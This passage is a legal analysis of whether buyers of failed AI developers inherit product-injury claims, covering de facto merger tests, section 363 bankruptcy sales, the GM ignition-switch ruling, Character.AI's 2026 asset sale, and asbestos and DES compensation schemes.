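Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI is the best-known example of a company hiring an AI developer's staff and licensing its technology. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's co-founders and most of its employees, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection kept its Pi chatbot, appointed a new chief executive and turned to business customers. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI later that year, and families have sued both companies.

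Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired staff from the company. Formally, this transferred very little, because Inflection still owned the technology and employees are not company property. Someone with an old claim about Pi, Inflection's chatbot, would sue Inflection. As long as Inflection could pay, *Foster* would rule out a claim against Microsoft under Michigan's test.

The answer might differ if a developer in that position passed the licence fee to its investors and kept only a few employees and an ageing model. New York courts don't require the seller to have formally dissolved. New York Civil Practice's *Corporate law* (2025) describes a ruling that a de facto merger can occur when a company loses its assets and becomes, in essence, a shell. The New York Courts' *Eloquence Corporation vs. Elba Jewelry Services, LLC et al* (2025) takes the same view and adds that mere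 continuation also covers a seller that is "effectively extinguished".

A claimant would still face two obstacles. Continuity of ownership is among the hallmarks of a de facto merger in the New York Courts' *Friedlander, Robert vs. Jack's Holdings Inc* (2025), and a cash fee gives the developer's investors no stake in the company that pays it. For mere continuation, courts look for a transfer of substantially all the assets, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the developer free to use the same models and license them to others. The claimant would have to persuade a court that the departing researchers were most of what the company had. That is often true of an AI developer, but the facts of these cases are all very different.

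### Lower prices, or no sale at all

Suppose the triage business would be worth $50 million without its old claims, and a buyer expects those claims to cost $8 million. A buyer that will inherit them offers $42 million, so the loss falls on the developer's shareholders. Cupp and Frost consider this the main advantage of the wider tests, because a developer that expects the discount has a reason to build a safer product. The New Jersey court made a similar point in *Ramirez*, calling the lower price a more accurate measure of the business's worth. The buyer also has a reason to compare the model's accuracy across groups of patients before signing, whereas Delaware's rule on reserves gives the developer a reason not to.

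The calculation works only if someone can estimate the $8 million. Two law professors, Richard Epstein and Marie Reilly, have argued that insurance is unrealistic for claims nobody can foresee, so the buyer bears the cost. A buyer that sees a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a $500 million liability could justify a discount of $5 million to $50 million, and $50 million is the whole price. It would also be risking its entire business, not just the purchase price.

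Epstein predicted that owners would respond by selling the assets in pieces to different buyers and liquidating the rest, which would leave victims with nobody to sue. The Michigan court had considered this possibility in *Turner* and thought it speculative, since a business usually fetches more whole than in parts. That was reasonable for a maker of printing machinery but is less convincing for an AI developer, whose weights, data and researchers are easy to separate and may each be worth most to a different company. New York's ruling on the two buyers of Hunter Boot would let some of these victims sue a buyer, but only in New York and only if that buyer carries on the business.

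Cupp and Frost reply that nobody has shown serious damage to business in the states with wider tests. This is weak evidence if California courts had held only two buyers liable by 1998, because buyers there may hardly have noticed the rule. Their stronger reply is that courts rarely hold a maker liable for a danger it could not have known about, so a buyer would seldom inherit a claim that was unforeseeable. The triage flaw was foreseeable, because a routine comparison between groups would have revealed it, and the buyer could have run one before the purchase.

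A cap on the buyer's liability could answer much of the objection about risking its whole business. Cupp and Frost mention a 2006 South Carolina statute that limits a successor's asbestos liability to the value of the old company's total gross assets at the time of the merger. A similar limit on AI sales would cap the triage buyer's loss at roughly what the acquired business was worth.

The Utah court pointed to another remedy, law professor Michael Green's proposal for statutes that would restrict dissolution and keep the old company's assets available to future claimants. Cupp and Frost doubt that states will pass effective laws of this kind. A company could reincorporate in a state without such a law, and future victims do not lobby because they don't know they will be victims.

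### Is the buyer still the same wrongdoer?

The reasons to pursue a successor include punishment as well as compensation. Mihailis Diamantis (2018) observed in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law* that companies that have committed crimes may rebrand, merge, replace their managers or change their line of business, sometimes to conceal or limit their liability. It is not obvious how many such changes a company can undergo before a court would be punishing a different one.

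Under American criminal law, a company that emerges from a merger or spin-off is always liable for its predecessor's crimes, according to Diamantis. *Successor Identity* (2019) proposes that a successor should be punishable only if it has inherited the organisational defect that caused or enabled the crime. Diamantis compares the problem to Dr Jekyll splitting into two bodies. Most people would want to know which one had inherited Hyde's character before punishing either for Hyde's murder. The proposed rule would give companies a strong reason to repair such defects when they reorganise, and would spare the shareholders and employees of a successor that has done so.

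Suppose the triage developer had committed a crime by hiding bad test results from a regulator, and could do so because its head of sales could overrule the safety team. Under Diamantis's test, a buyer that kept this arrangement would share the developer's guilt, even if it changed the company's name and replaced the model. The buyer would not share that guilt if it gave the safety team the final say, even if it kept the weights and the brand.

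Diamantis limits the proposal to punishment and says that civil law, which has other aims, needs a different theory of when two companies are the same. In the patient's case, for example, liability under the product line test depends on whether the buyer still sells the product and profits from its name, not on whether the buyer is better run. A buyer that reformed everything on its first day might therefore deserve no fine and still owe the patient damages.

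## Can a bankruptcy sale cut off people who do not yet know they were harmed?

Even where state law would make a buyer liable for the seller's products, a bankruptcy court can usually release the buyer from that liability. A developer in bankruptcy can therefore sell its models, brand and data free of old claims, and buyers pay more on those terms. The law is much less settled on whether such a sale can bind someone like the triage patient, who does not know at the time that she has a claim. The most important American ruling on this question came from General Motors' bankruptcy, and Character.AI's may raise it for an AI company.

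### How a free-and-clear sale works

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company reorganise or sell its business under a court's supervision. The company can include a sale in a plan, which its creditors vote on after reading a detailed disclosure statement, or it can sell under section 363, which requires only notice, a hearing and the judge's approval. A section 363 sale can close within weeks, which suits a company running out of cash. The company usually signs a contract with an opening bidder, called a stalking horse, whose offer sets the minimum price, and then holds an auction.

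Section 363(f) lets the company sell property "free and clear of any interest in such property" if at least one of five conditions holds:

- other law would permit such a sale anyway;
- the holder of the interest consents;
- the interest is a lien, such as a mortgage, and the price exceeds the value of all liens on the property;
- there is a genuine dispute about the interest;
- a court could compel the holder to accept money instead.

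An injury claim meets the last condition because a court would award only money. It is less clear that an injury claim is an "interest in property" at all. The Code's section on plans frees property from "claims and interests", whereas section 363(f) mentions only interests. On a literal reading, a section 363 sale would remove mortgages but not successor liability.

Most appeals courts that have ruled on the point read "interest" more broadly. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Delaware, considered American Airlines' purchase of TWA's business in bankruptcy. Some TWA employees had discrimination claims, and some flight attendants held travel vouchers from the settlement of a sex-discrimination suit. The court held that the claims and the vouchers were interests in TWA's property because they arose from running an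 airline with the assets that American bought. It also thought that allowing them to be enforced against American would be unfair to other creditors. As in a dissolution, creditors of equal rank share what is left proportionally. If the employees could collect in full from American, they would do better than creditors of equal or higher rank, and American would have paid less for the business.

The fairness argument assumes the injured people get a share of the price. The triage business in the earlier example is worth $50 million without its old claims and $42 million to a buyer that expects to inherit $8 million of them. Suppose the developer is bankrupt and also owes $72 million to suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

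| Type of sale | Price | Other creditors receive | Injured patients receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer inherits the old claims | $42 million | $42 million (58 per cent of their debts) | $8 million from the buyer (100 per cent) |
| Free and clear, and the patients file claims | $50 million | $45 million (62.5 per cent) | $5 million (62.5 per cent) |
| Free and clear, and the patients do not know | $50 million | $50 million (69 per cent) | Nothing |

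A free-and-clear sale treats everyone equally only if the patients know about their claims. Otherwise, the other creditors receive all of the higher price, and the increase comes at the patients' expense. A court could correct this by reserving the patients' $5 million, as courts have done through trusts in asbestos cases, but section 363 does not require it to.

Congress has made one exception for consumers. Since 2005, a buyer of consumer loans in a section 363 sale has remained subject to the borrowers' claims about those loans. The Code has no similar rule for people injured by a defective product.

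### Why a notice is no use to her

The US Constitution forbids courts to take away a legal right without due process. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that due process requires notice that is reasonably likely to reach the people concerned and gives them a chance to object. Bankruptcy courts therefore require a company to write to the creditors it knows of or could identify from its records with reasonable effort. For everyone else, a newspaper advertisement is normally enough. The company also announces a bar date, the deadline for filing claims, and a creditor who misses it usually gets nothing.

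The rule can be harsh. Chemetron, a manufacturer, left radioactive material at a site in Ohio. It went bankrupt in 1988 and advertised the deadline for filing claims in national and local newspapers. Four years later, people who had lived near the site or visited it sued over their illnesses. The Third Circuit decided in 1995 that Chemetron had not needed to trace everyone who might once have lived nearby, so the advertisements were sufficient. But in 2000 the same court let one claim go ahead, from a child born two years after the bankruptcy court approved Chemetron's plan. Nobody had represented future claimants in the bankruptcy.

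An advertisement can give useful notice to a supplier who is waiting for payment. In year 3, the triage patient would have read that a software company she had never heard of was selling its assets. She could not have acted on that without knowing that the company's model had scored her, that the score was wrong and that the error had made her illness worse, which she does not learn until year 8.

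The Third Circuit's decision in *In re Grossman's Inc.* (2010) leaves her little room to argue that she has no claim yet, and so nothing that the bar date or the sale could take away. Mary Van Brunt had remodelled her kitchen in 1977 with materials from Grossman's, a building-supply chain. The company went bankrupt in 1997, and she developed symptoms of an asbestos-related cancer in 2006. The court held that a claim arises when a person is exposed to the product, however late the illness appears. Van Brunt's claim could still survive on due process grounds, and the court told the lower courts to consider whether claimants knew they were at risk, whether the notice had come to their attention, and whether the company could have set up a trust for people who fell ill later.

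Claimants who had no contact with the product until after the sale are in a stronger position. Grumman Olson, a maker of truck bodies, sold its business through bankruptcy in 2003. In 2008 Denise Frederico was injured while driving a truck whose body the company had built in 1994. A federal court in New York ruled in 2012 that the sale order could not stop her from suing the buyer, because she could not have been notified in 2003 of a claim that arose from a later accident.

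### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors filed for bankruptcy in New York on 1 June 2009 and proposed to sell nearly all of its business to a new company controlled by the US Treasury, known as New GM. The court approved the sale on 5 July, and the sale closed on 10 July. New GM took the factories, the brands and the name. Old GM kept most of the debts, and its creditors were to receive shares in New GM. After state attorneys general and consumer groups objected, New GM agreed to pay for accidents after the closing, even in cars built by Old GM. The sale order freed New GM from most other claims.

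In February 2014, New GM began recalling cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and in a crash the airbags might not inflate. The recalls grew to about 2.6 million cars, most of which Old GM had built. Anton Valukas, a lawyer New GM hired to investigate, reported that an engineer had approved the switch in 2002 even though it did not meet the company's specification. The engineer later changed the part without changing its number, which misled colleagues trying to work out why newer cars did not have the problem. At least 24 of Old GM's engineers, managers and lawyers knew about the defect before the sale.

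Owners and crash victims sued New GM, which asked the bankruptcy court to enforce the 2009 order against them. In 2015 Judge Robert Gerber agreed that Old GM should have written to the owners. But he enforced the order against most of them, reasoning that he would have approved the same sale even if they had objected, because the country needed the company to survive and the alternative was liquidation.

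The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, largely reversed this in July 2016. Lawyers usually call its decision *Elliott*, after one of the claimants. Judge Denny Chin first held that the order could cover a claim only if the claim resulted from Old GM's conduct before the bankruptcy and the claimant had had some contact with the company by then. He then considered whether New GM could enforce the order against the people it did cover.

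| Claim against New GM | Did the sale order cover it? | Could the claimant sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury in a crash before the sale, caused by the switch | Yes | Yes, because Old GM gave no proper notice |
| Loss of a car's value because of the switch | Yes | Yes, for the same reason |
| Loss by someone who bought an Old GM car second-hand after the sale | No, because there was no earlier contact | Yes |
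| Wrongdoing by New GM itself | No | Yes |

In deciding whether Old GM had given adequate notice, Chin relied on a safety law that requires carmakers to keep records of their first buyers so that they can send recalls. Old GM therefore knew whom to write to, and it knew, or should have known, what was wrong with the cars. An advertisement about the sale that didn't mention the switch was not an adequate substitute for writing to those buyers.

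Chin also rejected the argument that objecting would have made no difference. The 2009 sale was negotiated, and the buyer had made concessions to people who objected. Drivers whose cars had a potentially lethal defect might have won concessions too, when the government was trying to reassure the public about GM's cars. Nobody could say what they would have obtained, but Chin was unwilling to assume they would have obtained nothing.

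In 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear New GM's appeal. The claimants still had to prove that New GM was liable as a successor under state law, since *Elliott* only removed the sale order as a barrier to their claims. Many of the people with the worst injuries did not need the ruling, because New GM had set up a compensation fund that accepted claims from crashes before and after the sale. The fund paid about $595 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. New GM was a rich company facing a scandal, which gave it reasons to compensate victims that the small buyer of a failed AI developer probably would not have.

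### Would the GM ruling save the triage claim?

If the triage developer had sold its business through a bankruptcy court in year 3, the sale order would probably cover the patient's claim. Under *Grossman's*, she already had a claim by then because she had been scored and had fallen ill. Her case against the buyer would depend on whether she had adequate notice of the sale.

*Elliott* helps her less than it first appears to, because the ruling depends on what Old GM knew or should have known. Chin accepted that an advertisement is enough for claims that a company has no reason to know about. The triage developer had never compared the model's accuracy across groups of patients, and it had no list of those patients because the hospital kept their names. A buyer would argue that she was an unknown creditor, like Chemetron's neighbours.

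Her best reply is that the developer should have known about the flaw, since a routine comparison would have exposed it, and could have sent her a letter through the hospital. If courts accept this, a developer gains nothing under the notice rule by avoiding the comparison. A careful buyer would want the developer to run it and write to the patients before the sale, because a sale order is worth more if it can survive a challenge ten years later. But no court has yet decided whether failing to audit a model counts as having reason to know about its errors.

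### Character.AI goes to auction

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

The lawsuits had also deterred buyers. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a declaration by the company's investment banker, who said that another bank had approached about 28 parties since August 2025. The parties liked the product but thought "the litigation and regulatory overhang" too great, and the only proposal was unusable. This is close to the deterrent effect that Allen predicted in *RegO*, although the company's heavy losses must also have discouraged buyers.

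Many of the claims were public long before the bankruptcy. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the case settled in October 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Kentucky sued in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the two founders as defendants. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts private lawsuits against the company. States can generally continue suits that enforce their laws, but they must collect any money through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

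Character.ai divided its assets between two buyers and announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 million | Over $32 million, including non-cash value |
| What it gets | A permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and some of the company's own legal claims | The brand, website, apps and AI models, with adult users' accounts and chats |
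| What it does not get | The consumer app and the chat histories | Accounts of users under 18 and their data |

The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, and an investment fund, Octave Fund I, backs Smirks and Pangs, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Another company, Immersive Holdings, will take over the purchase if Smirks and Pangs fails to complete it.

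Judge Brendan Shannon scheduled the hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026. As of 5 December, the court had approved neither, and the company expected to close both around the end of the month.

### What the buyers leave behind

According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, the company asked to sell its assets free of all claims "to the fullest extent authorized by section 363". This protection may not matter much to Disney, because a company that licenses technology without taking over the product would rarely be a successor under state law anyway. But Smirks and Pangs plans to run the same chatbots, on the same models, under the same name, so it looks very much like the buyer of the ladder factory in *Ray v. Alad*. In a state with the product line test, a user whom the chatbots had harmed before the sale might well be able to sue Smirks and Pangs, which the sale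 order is meant to prevent.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November requires the court's order to find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the closing (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The order must also let the chats move to the buyer without anyone's further consent, and must not impose duties that the buyer has not accepted. The company's promises in the contract about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators expire when the sale closes. If one turns out to be false, the buyer will have no claim over it and little reason to investigate.

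The buyer does take on some debts. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, these include the "cure costs", or overdue bills, of contracts it wants to keep. The original list had 55 such contracts. A supplier on the list will get its overdue bills paid in full because the buyer needs its services, while an injured user can claim only against what remains in the bankrupt company. This fits poorly with the argument that free-and-clear sales keep creditors equal, although paying the supplier also supports the sale price by keeping the business alive.

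The remaining money may cover only part of what the company owes. Disney had paid $7.5 million of its price before the bankruptcy, so the two sales should bring in about $37 million in new cash. The debts exceed $50 million, not counting damages for injuries. The company also has to pay its lawyers and bankers and cover its losses until the sales close.

### The states, the ombudsman and the chats

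Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale, mainly over privacy. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the company planned to sell the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) notes that the data include location details and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged.

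Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) lists the states' other objections. The contract did not bind the buyer to the existing privacy policy or require it to honour requests for deletion. It named no parent company or investors, and the buyer was one day old when Character.AI chose it. The states also alleged that Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not disclosed to the court or to users. They asked the court to at least exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale. According to Jones, they also wanted models trained on such data excluded, and cited orders in which a federal regulator had made companies delete models.

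Under bankruptcy law, a company that has promised customers not to pass on their data can sell it only in a way that fits the promise, or after a court has considered the sale with help from a consumer privacy ombudsman. It was unclear whether Character.AI had made such a promise. The company said in its policy that it did not sell personal information for money, but the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, found the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). The court ordered the appointment, and Lucy Thomson took the post in November. Her job is to advise the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy, and it does not include speaking for people with undiscovered injuries.

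The closest precedent is the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in 2025 with the DNA data of about 13 million customers. States wanted each customer's express consent before a sale, and the company said this was impractical, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A non-profit institute controlled by 23andMe's founder won the bidding. Several states dropped their opposition in return for safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to have their data deleted. The court approved the sale, which closed on 14 July 2025. The outcome suggests that states can win conditions on how a buyer treats data, but that a court will not necessarily require every customer's consent.

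Character.AI made one large concession, promising in its 2 December announcement that no accounts of users under 18, and none of their associated data, would go to Smirks and Pangs. In response to critics, it also said that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the chats were moving so that people could keep using their accounts.

The promise does not mention models that may have learned from children's chats, although the company states in its documentation that it trains on users' conversations. It is also unclear how the promise applies to someone who used the service at 16 and is now 19. That group could be large, since the company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The states had asked the court to protect chats written by minors, regardless of the writer's current age.

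### Users who have not yet connected the harm to the chatbot

The families who have already sued knew about their claims before October 2026 and can take part in the bankruptcy. One minor filed a statement on the sale through a guardian. In this case, late discovery is an issue only for users whom nobody has identified yet. Such a user might be an adult who has slowly withdrawn from friends over two years of conversations with a chatbot, and who in 2030 reads research that explains why.

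The sale procedure gave people who did not yet know they were harmed almost no chance to object. The company posted the court's notice on its blog on 5 November, and objections to the sale were due on 18 November. It named Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on 14 November and filed the signed contract on 16 November, two days before the deadline for objecting to that choice. After the auction, people could object only on narrow grounds, such as how the company ran the auction or changes to the opening bidder's contract.

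According to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026), an early version of the sale rules would have treated a creditor's failure to object as consent, but the court removed this from the final version. Consent is one of the five conditions in section 363(f), and users who don't know they were injured won't object. The buyer can still rely on the condition that a claimant could be compelled to accept money instead.

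If the user sues Smirks and Pangs in 2030, the dispute will be about notice, and some facts would favour the user. Character.AI has account details for its users, so it could have written to them, much as Old GM could have written to its customers. It had also given some users risk scores. If the states are right that it told bidders about safety failures but not the public, that resembles Old GM's silence about the ignition switch. But the lawsuits against Character.AI were national news, whereas hardly anyone outside GM had heard of the switch in 2009, so a court might decide that an adult user had enough information to ask questions. The answer could differ between users the company had flagged and those it had no reason to worry about.

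A user who kept talking to the chatbots after the sale could also sue Smirks and Pangs over how it ran the service. In *Elliott*, the sale order did not protect New GM from claims about its own conduct. If Smirks and Pangs receives adult users' risk scores along with their accounts, it will also find it hard to argue that it did not know who was in danger. It would be difficult, though, to separate harm done in 2025 from harm done in 2027.

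Public reports on the case describe no reserve for users with undiscovered injuries, no representative to argue for them, and no requirement that the buyer keep the old models, chats or safety tests for future lawsuits. The terms could change at the hearing, but the November contract lets the buyer refuse duties it has not accepted, so a judge who added one would risk losing the sale.

The evidence is meanwhile going to different places. The models and the adults' chats are due to go to Smirks and Pangs, and most of the staff have gone to Disney. The minors' chats will stay with the bankrupt company, which did not say in its announcement what will happen to them once there is no business left to run. Deleting them would serve the children's privacy, which the states are trying to protect, but it would also destroy the best record of what the chatbots told those children. Some of the children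 may need that record when they are old enough to sue.

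## How were asbestos and drug victims paid after the makers had failed?

Some of the children whose chats stay with Character.AI may not recognise an injury until they are adults. Many victims of asbestos and of the drug DES faced a similar delay, and courts, governments and companies have used four main methods to compensate them.

| | Who paid | Who qualified | What they had to prove | Share of the loss covered |
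|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manville trust, United States | The company, mostly in cash, shares and insurance money | Anyone its asbestos had made ill or would make ill later | A diagnosis and some exposure | Mostly 5 to 10 per cent |
| James Hardie fund, Australia | The group that had cut its asbestos subsidiaries loose | People with claims against those subsidiaries | An ordinary injury claim | All of it so far |
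| Market-share liability for DES, California | The surviving makers | People who could not tell whose pills had harmed them | That DES caused the injury, and that the defendants sold much of it | The defendants' combined market share |
| Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme, United Kingdom | Today's employers' insurers | Workers with one asbestos cancer and nobody to sue | A diagnosis, negligent exposure at work and a failed search for an insurer | 80 and later 100 per cent of an average award, which inflation then eroded |

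### The Manville trust

Johns-Manville, once the world's largest maker of asbestos products, filed for chapter 11 bankruptcy in 1982. It filed while still solvent because thousands of people were suing it and it could not tell how many more would fall ill. The court appointed a lawyer to negotiate for future claimants, the people who had already breathed in the company's asbestos but were not yet ill. The company left bankruptcy in 1988 after handing its present and future asbestos injury claims to a new trust. The court issued a channelling injunction, which required claimants to go to the trust instead of suing the company.

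Lederer (2005) told a US Senate committee that the trust received about $2.2 billion in 1988. The highest forecast had been about 100,000 claims. By March 1990 more than 150,000 had come in, and the trust had settled 22,386 of them for an average of $42,000, or about $940 million in total. It had effectively run out of cash for its current bills, and some 130,000 people were still waiting.

After years of litigation, the trust adopted a different rule in 1995. It puts a value on each claim and pays everyone the same percentage of that value. The table applies the percentages to a claim worth $350,000, the trust's 2013 value for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen (Pennsylvania General Assembly, 2013).

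| Date | Percentage | Payment on a $350,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 2000 | 10 | $35,000 |
| From June 2001 | 5 | $17,500 |
| April 2013 | 7.5 | $26,250 |
| Late 2024 | 5.1 | $17,850 |

By September 2005 the trust had received more than 690,000 claims, almost seven times the highest forecast. It has nevertheless paid out over twice what it started with, partly because it owned most of Manville's shares, which became valuable as the company recovered. *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, by Motley Rice, a claimants' law firm with an advisory role at the trust, puts the total paid at over $5 billion, shared among more than a million claimants. Berkshire Hathaway bought Manville in 2001, and the company is still in business.

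In 1994 Congress wrote this trust arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. The court must appoint a representative for future claimants, and at least 75 per cent of the current claimants who vote must accept the plan, as the American Bankruptcy Institute explains. By 2011 there were 60 such trusts holding about $37 billion in total, according to the GAO (2011), Congress's auditor.

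In 2010, RAND examined 26 of the largest asbestos trusts, with funding partly from asbestos defendants and insurers. The trusts paid between 1.1 and 100 percent of a claim's set value, with a median of 25 percent. The median trust paid $27,000 on a standard mesothelioma claim, though one person can often collect from several trusts. After the bankruptcy ends, trustees still need the consent of the representative for future claimants to change how the trust pays.

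The trusts require much less proof than a court. The consulting firm Bates White found that for mesothelioma they typically require a diagnosis at least ten years after the first exposure, and often accept a co-worker's account as proof of that exposure. This makes them cheap to run. RAND calculated that about 95 per cent of what the trusts spent in 2008 went to claimants, compared with 69 per cent of what defendants and insurers had spent on asbestos lawsuits up to 2002. Neither figure deducts what claimants paid their own lawyers, and the first leaves out the cost of negotiating the trusts.

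An AI developer can't use section 524(g), because Congress limited it to asbestos. But a bankruptcy judge can appoint a representative for future claimants without it, as one did when Takata went bankrupt over exploding airbags. This would be the easiest part of the Manville model to use in an AI case. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, a representative could have asked the court to set aside some of the sale proceeds for users with undiscovered injuries.

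Manville's source of funding is harder to reproduce. Manville had a business that could keep earning money to compensate its victims, whereas Character.AI was losing money and is selling nearly everything it has. Forecasts of the number of claims would probably be worse too. Manville's planners had decades of medical research into asbestos workers and still got the number badly wrong. An AI fund would start with far less evidence, so it should probably pay a low percentage of each claim at first and more later if money remains. Paying early claimants in full, as Manville's trust first tried to do, favours the people who discover their injuries soonest.

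### James Hardie leaves its subsidiaries behind

James Hardie was Australia's largest maker of asbestos building products. In February 2001 the group transferred two subsidiaries that had made these products to a new foundation, with A$293 million to pay their victims. It announced that the money would cover all legitimate claims, relying on an actuary's estimate of A$286 million. Later that year it put a new Dutch company at the head of the group. When it asked a court to approve this restructuring, it told the court that the old Australian parent could still call on the Dutch company for up to A$1.9 billion. The group cancelled that right in 2003.

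By then the foundation was heading for insolvency. David Jackson, a barrister who led an inquiry for New South Wales, reported in September 2004 that the liabilities were probably at least A$1.5 billion, about five times what the foundation had received. Because the subsidiaries were separate companies, their victims had no clear legal right to the group's money. Under threat of boycotts and special legislation, James Hardie negotiated with unions, victims' groups and state governments, and in 2007 its shareholders approved a new compensation fund.

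James Hardie pays the fund up to 35 per cent of its operating cash flow each year, depending on what the fund needs. Claimants must prove their cases much as they would in court, and the fund has so far paid them in full. James Hardie earns most of its money from American housebuilding, so its contributions fell when that market collapsed. The fund needed government help to keep paying in full, and New South Wales arranged a loan of up to A$320 million in 2010. An actuary estimates the remaining claims every year. The latest estimate, KPMG's *Valuation of Asbestos-Related Disease Liabilities of former James Hardie entities* (2026), went to the fund, with copies to the company and the state government.

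An AI group could do something similar by moving the subsidiaries that supplied its old models into a foundation and keeping its new models elsewhere. The foundation would look adequately funded if the group chose the estimate of future claims, particularly if nobody had yet looked for latent harm. An independent estimate would help, and so would a guarantee from the parent company, if the group could not cancel it on its own.

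A yearly contribution suits AI better than a lump sum, because nobody has to forecast the total correctly at the start. But it requires a company that still earns money. It could work for a developer that belongs to a profitable group, but it would not help the triage patient, whose developer no longer exists. The pressure that made James Hardie pay would also be hard to reproduce. Unions supported its victims, and the public associated their disease with its products, whereas patients whom a triage model scored too low may not know about one another.

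### Dividing the bill when nobody knows who made the pill

American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages from the 1940s until 1971. That year, doctors in Boston linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in young women, after finding that the mothers of seven out of eight patients had taken it while pregnant. Few daughters could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. About 200 companies had sold DES, many using an identical formula, and pharmacies often treated the brands as interchangeable. By the time the daughters fell ill, records had disappeared and some of the makers had closed.

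In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let Judith Sindell sue several makers of the drug DES without identifying which one had made the pills her mother took. She still had to prove that DES had injured her, and to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then owed a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could show that it had not made the pills. The court reasoned that, over many cases, each maker would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

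In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court decided that no maker has to pay more than its own share of the damages. If a daughter wins $1 million and one of the four companies that supplied the market has dissolved, she cannot collect that company's share from the other three.

| Maker | Market share | Payment under California's rule | Payment if survivors covered the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 per cent | $400,000 | $500,000 |
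| B | 25 per cent | $250,000 | $312,500 |
| C | 15 per cent | $150,000 | $187,500 |
| D (dissolved) | 20 per cent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | 100 per cent | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under California's rule, the daughter loses $200,000 because D is out of business. Under the alternative, she would recover the full amount, but A, B and C would be paying for pills they did not sell.

New York adopted its own version of market-share liability in 1989. In 1986, its legislature had given DES victims whose time to sue had expired another year to file. Lawmakers could do the same for an AI harm discovered after the deadline to sue, although reopening the deadline would not restore a dissolved defendant.

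Courts have been wary of using market shares to assign liability when products are not equally dangerous. Ohio's Supreme Court refused to do this for asbestos in 1987 because asbestos products varied so much in risk. But in 2005 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a child sue the makers of lead paint pigments under a related rule, even though the pigments were not chemically identical.

AI models can differ much more than that. Suppose A, B, C and D supplied triage models instead of pills, with the same market shares. The models from A, B and C each wrongly marked 1 per cent of their patients as non-urgent, and D's wrongly marked 10 per cent. Among 10,000 patients, A's model would make 40 errors, B's 25, C's 15 and D's 200. A would owe 40 per cent of each victim's damages, although its model made only 14 per cent of the errors. A court could correct for this by weighting each market share by the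 model's error rate. The court would then need test results for every version in use at the time, since an update can change the error rate.

The triage patient doesn't need this rule, because the hospital should know which model it bought. The rule could help someone who can't tell which system was involved. The closest parallel to DES would be a case where several companies offered the same freely downloadable model and the user can no longer find out which company's product gave the harmful answers. The products would contain identical weights, though fine-tuning or different safety filters could make one more dangerous than another.

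### A levy on today's insurers

Britain's *Mesothelioma Act 2014* set up a scheme for workers with mesothelioma whose employer no longer exists and whose employer's insurer nobody can trace. Every insurer that now sells employers' liability cover pays a levy based on its market share, whether or not it ever insured the employer. The law had long required employers to carry this insurance, and the industry acknowledged that it had failed to keep adequate records, according to the Department for Work and Pensions. The government had considered leaving the fund to the insurers' trade association, but expected some insurers to refuse to pay and so gain an advantage over the rest.

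According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Diffuse Mesothelioma Payment Scheme* (2025), an applicant must send a diagnosis, an employment history, a witness statement about the exposure and the results of a search for the insurer. Someone who can still sue an employer or insurer does not qualify. The Act also allows a technical committee to decide disputes over whether an insurer covered a particular employer, so they need not go to court.

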